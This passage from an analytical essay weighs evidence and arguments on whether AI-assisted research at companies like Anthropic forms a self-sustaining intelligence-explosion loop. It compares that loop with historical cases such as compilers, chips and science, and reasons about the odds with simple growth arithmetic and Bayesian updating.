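Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what the figure would mean literally, which is that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each real hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that such answers provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

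However, an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point is worth more than the last, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Naam, whose argument about Intel and Google appears at the beginning, returned to the subject the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but argues that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. By contrast, the 9 percent estimate falls short of the threshold by a factor of only 1.7.

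Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two sides probably disagree about the model's inputs. With a threshold of 15 percent, his shortfall would mean that each point makes research only 1.5 to 3 percent more productive. Over 16 points, the total gain would be 27 to 60 percent, instead of the 300 percent that Anthropic's staff reported. Both sides therefore think the loop was too weak to sustain itself in September. They disagree about how much AI had helped by then, which nobody had measured well.

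A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. The arithmetic is the same as for the social multiplier in intelligence scores. If each point of capability contributes a fraction g of the next point, and staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, capability eventually rises 1 ÷ (1 − g) times as fast as it would without the feedback.

| Gain in research productivity per point | Fraction of the next point it pays for | Eventual speed of progress |
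|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (low end of Naam's range) | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 3% (high end of Naam's range) | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 6% | 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 9% (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 15% | 1 | no limit |

This allows a rough comparison with the evidence from November. METR's figures imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, or a gain of about 6 percent per point. Tadepalli's accounting lowers this gain to about 4 percent. Naam's range corresponds to a speed-up factor of at most 1.25, which is only just compatible with the lowest figures that METR considers reasonable. The November evidence therefore suggests that Naam's estimate is too low, but gives no reason to think that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

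A speed-up of 1.7 doesn't rule out a loop above the threshold either, because such a loop would pass through 1.7 on its way to much larger speed-ups. The table shows speeds that a loop would settle into only after some time, so a company whose progress is still accelerating may have a stronger loop than its present speed suggests. Researchers would need more than one year of data from one company to tell the difference. They would need to see the pace keep rising while staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

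### Delegating tasks and automating research

In September 2026 Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists who doubted that AI was speeding up science, argued that a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating the process. It could let AI write all its code and run all its experiments and still rely on people to decide what to investigate and when to give up on an idea. Those decisions would be the fixed human stage, and speeding up the delegated tasks further would help less and less.

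This objection is hard to dismiss on the available evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's measurements use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies train their models on the same kind of task, rewarding correct answers. Good scores on these tasks don't show that a model can do research in which nobody knows beforehand what a right answer would look like.

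Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the scientists who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents did well at the engineering and very badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

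Proponents answer that choosing what to do is also a task, and that AI is getting better at it. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues add that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. They also argue that an explosion could still happen if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

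This answers the claim that research can never be automated, but not the claim that it hasn't been yet. Picking the better of several next steps is much easier than thinking of a new direction, and the comparison covers only some of the situations researchers face. The NeurIPS experiment is closer to real research, but it tested models that companies have since replaced, so its results may soon be out of date.

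Cunningham and colleagues point out that the acceleration could also remain narrow. An AI company's models could keep getting better at improving algorithms in a self-sustaining loop, and its customers might notice little difference.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers were divided over an intelligence explosion before most of this evidence appeared. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into systems that could do research by themselves, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. The companies'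 researchers know more about what the newest models can do, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Of the 182 people invited, those who agreed to talk may have taken the idea more seriously than those who did not.

In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better software, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 8 percent. By May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

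Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all the research, and the central estimates of how quickly AI research gets harder still held, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They accept that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close to it.

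The boldest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a later update raised this to about 75 percent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

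METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029.

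That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. The estimate depends on redacted evidence and on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. With Tadepalli's 44 percent, the speed-up would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The forecast also assumes that AI will soon be able to do the parts of research that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did worst at.

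## What separates the cases: better tools or a better mind

AI companies are the last of the eight cases in which a technology helps to improve itself. The table compares all eight.

| Case | What improves | What does the improving | What stays fixed | Time for one turn | Does the gain repeat? | How growth behaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Accuracy, speed and power | Toolmakers with older tools | Human inventing and judging | Years to decades | Yes | Large gains, no clear acceleration |
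| Compilers | Speed of programs | The compiler itself, or engineers rewriting it | The source code, or engineers' thinking | Minutes, or years for a rewrite | Once alone, repeatedly with engineers | About 1 to 5% a year |
| Computer chips | Number of transistors | Engineers with computers | Engineers' thinking, physical experiments | About two years | Yes | About 35% a year with growing effort, later slower |
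| Organizations | Tools and working methods | Staff | How fast people think and talk | Months to years | Partly, since companies forget | Fast when young, then slower |
| Science | Knowledge and instruments | Scientists with instruments | Scientists' thinking and lifespans | Years to decades | Yes | Fairly steady, with many more researchers |
| Intelligence scores and schooling | Test scores and knowledge | Families, schools and peers | The brain's design | About 25 years, less among adults | Yes, but probably shrinking | Rose for a century, then slowed or fell |
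| World economy | Technology and population | Everyone | Each person's thinking speed | About a generation | Yes | Sped up over thousands of years, slower since the 1960s |
| AI companies | AI models | Researchers and AI | Choosing what to investigate, so far | Months | Yes | Recently about twice as fast at one company |

A feedback loop can repeat quickly without producing explosive growth. A compiler can recompile itself in minutes, but doing so improves it only once. The world economy took about a generation to raise each new group of inventors, yet it is the only case in which growth sped up over thousands of years. The most likely reason is that the economy produced more inventors as it grew. Better lathes and chips made their designers more productive but did not increase their number.

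Human thinking was a fixed part of nearly every loop in the table. It may have prevented explosions, but the table can't establish that without similar loops that ran without people. The closest examples are a compiler compiling itself and Eurisko running overnight between Lenat's checks. Both ran out of improvements, so removing people is not enough to produce an explosion. But both were so weak at making improvements that they provide little evidence about machines as capable as human researchers.

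### The intelligence that does the improving

Proponents of an intelligence explosion say that the old loops improved tools, while AI research improves a mind. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that a self-improving machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Yudkowsky had made the same contrast some years earlier, arguing that people learn and practise, and their discoveries help them make more discoveries, but their brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years.

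In 2008 Yudkowsky described human achievements as a stack. The design of a bridge depends on knowledge of gravity, which depends on the methods of science. Those methods depend on how human brains work, and natural selection shaped the brains. A change near the bottom affects everything above it, but people have only been able to change the upper layers.

An AI might be able to change the lower ones. If it writes a chess program, the AI itself stays the same. But if it finds a better method for storing and recalling memories, and its own thinking uses a method of that kind, it can install the new one and do its next task better, including the task of improving itself again.

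Hal Finney, a programmer, doubted that this example was so simple. A new method might store memories more reliably but recall them more slowly, and it isn't obvious whether that would be an improvement. He also asked whether faster recall would make the AI fundamentally more intelligent or merely faster, like a compiler that has compiled itself. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge a change by how much it helped with other work. His answer explains how the AI could recognize an improvement, but not how much one improvement would help it find the next.

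Yudkowsky's main evidence that the lower layers matter is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, but people can do far more than three times as much as chimpanzees. He infers that modest changes in a brain can have enormous effects. Accumulated knowledge accounts for part of the difference, but chimpanzees lack the brains to acquire and use it.

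He concluded from this that an AI improving itself would almost certainly either stall or explode, because only a very precise rate of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. That conclusion is too strong, since any returns exponent between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues indefinitely without exploding.

### People together with their tools

Critics such as Chollet and Naam reply that the intelligence doing the improving has always included people's tools and records as well as their brains. In the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet even says that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

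Tyler applies the idea to programming in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. When he started, his computer had 32 kilobytes of memory, and the screen used most of it. He wrote instructions for the processor directly and spent much of his time making programs fit in the memory that was left. Software now does most of that work, and other tools find errors or reorganize code without changing what it does. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to say that the explosion can't have started because individual people are no more intelligent than before. Networks of people and machines design today's machines, and those networks have been improving all along.

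If Tyler is right, sceptics have a better argument than "this is nothing new". Research productivity fell in most fields even though the combination of people and tools doing the research was itself improving. Improvement at that rate was therefore not enough to keep up with harder problems.

But tools did not improve every part of the combination equally. Yudkowsky guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research by a factor of at most 5, while researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of 50. These guesses correspond to elasticities of about 0.23 for computers and 0.57 for thinking. They are one man's guesses, but they allow a direct comparison of tools and minds. The historical record includes the effect of much faster computers but almost none of the effect of faster thinking. If Chollet is right that brains were never a bottleneck,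 the elasticity for thinking must be close to zero. That is hard to believe, because AI research consists largely of having ideas and interpreting results.

Hanson objected to the distinction itself. He argued that many important innovations let people change something they had previously had to accept, and that each made it easier to improve other things. He asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive.

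Yudkowsky replied that no one can predict what the new feedback loop will do from a description too general to include it. He compared this to using the ordinary gas laws to predict how a gas will behave when it is so compressed that it becomes a black hole. The analogy shows that an old pattern can break down, but physicists have a well-tested theory of when a black hole will form. Nobody has a comparable theory for minds, so Hanson's question about how similar the old and new loops are remains open.

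Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, state the critics' case more carefully. They distinguish *intelligence*, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a broader ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, they say, while human techne has improved greatly. They therefore accept both Yudkowsky's claim about brains and Tyler's claim about people with tools, which shows that the two sides mostly agree on the facts.

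Jebari and Lundborg then argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. They conclude that a machine would pass the people with the least techne long before those with the most, and that human organizations could keep control of it. But the time this takes also depends on how fast the machine improves. If the people with the most techne have 1,000 times as much as those with the least, the range is about ten doublings. A machine that doubles its techne every year would cross it in about ten years, and one that doubles it every month would take about ten months. The argument also covers only the period when machines are overtaking people, so it doesn't show whether they would improve faster afterwards.

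### Cases that don't fit the distinction

Writing is a tool that stores knowledge outside the brain, but learning to read also changes the brain by training part of the visual system to recognize letters. A person with paper can follow arguments and do calculations that are too long to hold in memory. Writing therefore made inventors more capable, and it helped people make almost every later invention, including the printing press, which spread writing further. It did not start an explosion by itself, because using a better alphabet does not make people much better at inventing alphabets.

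Schooling is harder to classify. It raises scores on intelligence tests, and better-educated people can build better schools, so it fits Muehlhauser and Salamon's phrase about improving the intelligence that does the improving. It does not fit Yudkowsky's version, though proponents often treat the two as the same idea. When a commenter pointed out that brains rewire themselves, for instance when a blind person learns Braille, Yudkowsky explained that by "constant brains" he meant brains that learn in a constant way. Schooling changes what people learn but not the brain's learning mechanism.

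Redesigning the mind itself isn't enough for an intelligence explosion either, because growth can still be slow. Another commenter asked about people who edit the genes that build their children's brains. Yudkowsky thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society, but that the process would not be an intelligence explosion, partly because children take 18 years to grow up. Even if each generation became 5 percent better at improving the next, the gain would be less than 0.3 percent a year.

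An AI model raises the same problem. Its trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are the closest thing it has to a brain. Developers surround them with ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory. The model can rewrite this software in seconds without changing its weights. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord expects that a fixed model repeatedly redesigning this software would find some improvements but would be very unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion.

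Ord's reason is that this software contributes only a little to research ability, not that it lies outside the mind, so it doesn't support the tool-versus-mind distinction. New weights can be just as limited. If extra training makes a model better only at chess, its developers have changed its "brain" without helping it build a successor. A new memory system that let an agent learn from months of failed experiments could help a great deal, even though it is just software around the model.

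Yudkowsky once made much the same point with Engelbart's computer mouse. He said the world might have had a problem if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. The mouse would still have been a tool, but it would have been dangerous because it made the person designing the next one smarter.

### How much of the loop speeds up

The distinction between tools and minds is therefore a proxy for how much faster the whole loop runs when its product improves, which researchers can measure, at least in principle. The proxy has been useful because tools sped up calculation, drawing and manufacturing much more than they sped up the search for ideas. But a loop that produces better minds is still weak if each successor takes 18 years to arrive. A large supply of ordinary minds can also make a loop strong, as it probably did for most of economic history.

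Some proponents define an explosion without requiring a mind to rewrite itself. The Alignment Forum's page *intelligence explosion* defines it as fast, consistent returns over a long period on the work a machine puts into improving its own cognitive powers. The standard example is a machine improving its own software, but the definition also covers one that uses its intelligence to take over other computers or build better ones. Forethought likewise distinguishes explosions by how much AI improves: only its software, its software and chips, or everything needed to produce it.

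Self-compiling compilers show that speed alone is not enough. A loop's strength depends on how much its product speeds up each turn and how much each turn still improves the product. The drop-in test measures the combined effect of the two, provided researchers have time to use the better product and see what they discover. For AI, the test would give one group of researchers a better model and another the old one, with the same staff and computing power, and compare how much each group improves the next model. Surveys and counts of code are poor substitutes for this experiment.

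The quality of a mind may still matter apart from its speed. Some discoveries might be beyond any number of ordinary researchers, just as a thousand people who can't read music won't write a symphony by working faster. A test that only timed familiar tasks would miss this advantage. In *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked for models of growth in cognitive intelligence specifically, rather than general "technological acceleration". Most of the old cases concern technological acceleration, so they provide very little information about what would happen if the quality of minds improved.

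### From old cases to a new one

How much should six loops that did not explode lower our expectation that AI will? The six are machine tools, compilers, chips, organizations, science and schooling. A simple answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explains with coins in his reply to Chollet. If something has happened M times and failed to happen N times, the rule gives:

probability that it happens next time = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

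After four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is 1 in 6. After six loops and no explosions, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. If we add the world economy and count its acceleration as an explosion, the chance rises to 2 in 9, or 22 percent. If we instead split the six cases into 100 separate technologies, none of which exploded, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

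The answer depends heavily on how we count the cases, and they are not independent, because chip designers use compilers and scientists use chips. The rule also assumes that nothing relevant distinguishes one case from the next. Yudkowsky points out that it would not account for the pattern in coin flips that alternate between heads and tails. If the next loop has no people in it, the rule would also not account for how much of the work people did in all six earlier loops.

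A small example in Bayesian terms allows for that difference. Bayes' rule says to multiply the initial probability of each explanation by how likely it made the evidence, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose there are three possible explanations, with made-up initial probabilities:

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of six loops with no explosion | Updated probability | Chance that a loop without people explodes |
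|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems get harder too fast for any improver | 40% | 100% | 49.8% | 0% |
| People are too slow, and the loop explodes without them | 40% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Every loop has an even chance of exploding, with or without people | 20% | 1.6% (1 in 64) | 0.4% | 50% |

The six historical cases lower the chance of an explosion from 10 percent to 0.2 percent for another loop that includes people, but leave it at 50 percent for a loop without people. They almost rule out the idea that explosions are common everywhere. But neither these cases nor sixty more of the same kind could show whether explosions failed to happen because the problems were hard or because people were slow, since both explanations predict exactly what happened.

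The 50 percent comes from the made-up starting figures and is not a forecast. For someone who initially gave 70 percent to hard problems and 10 percent to slow people, the six historical cases would lower the chance from 20 percent to about 13 percent, but the starting figures still matter more than the cases.

Evidence can help show whether slow people or hard problems limit progress only if it fits one explanation better than the other. Eurisko worked mostly without people and still ran out of good ideas. Suppose that result was two-thirds as likely if slow people are the limit as it was if hard problems are. Starting from even odds, the chance that people are the limit falls to 40 percent. If the recent acceleration at Anthropic is twice as likely under the slow-people explanation, that chance then rises to 57 percent. Both ratios overstate the strength of the evidence, since Eurisko was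 a very weak improver and extra computing power may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The long acceleration of the world economy also counts against the idea that problems always get harder too fast for growth to accelerate, although the early data are poor.

AI may not remove people from the loop. If there is a 60 percent chance that it takes over every essential stage, and a 50 percent chance that a loop without people explodes, the overall chance is about 30 percent. A sceptic can therefore also use the old cases as evidence about whether AI will take over every essential stage. Steam engines replaced muscles, and computers replaced the clerks who did calculations by hand. Each time, the work left to people limited the pace of progress, much as Vinding expects other bottlenecks to appear once programming is no longer one. This history is a good reason to suspect that AI will depend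 on people for longer than its developers expect, but it contains no example of machines as capable as people working without them.
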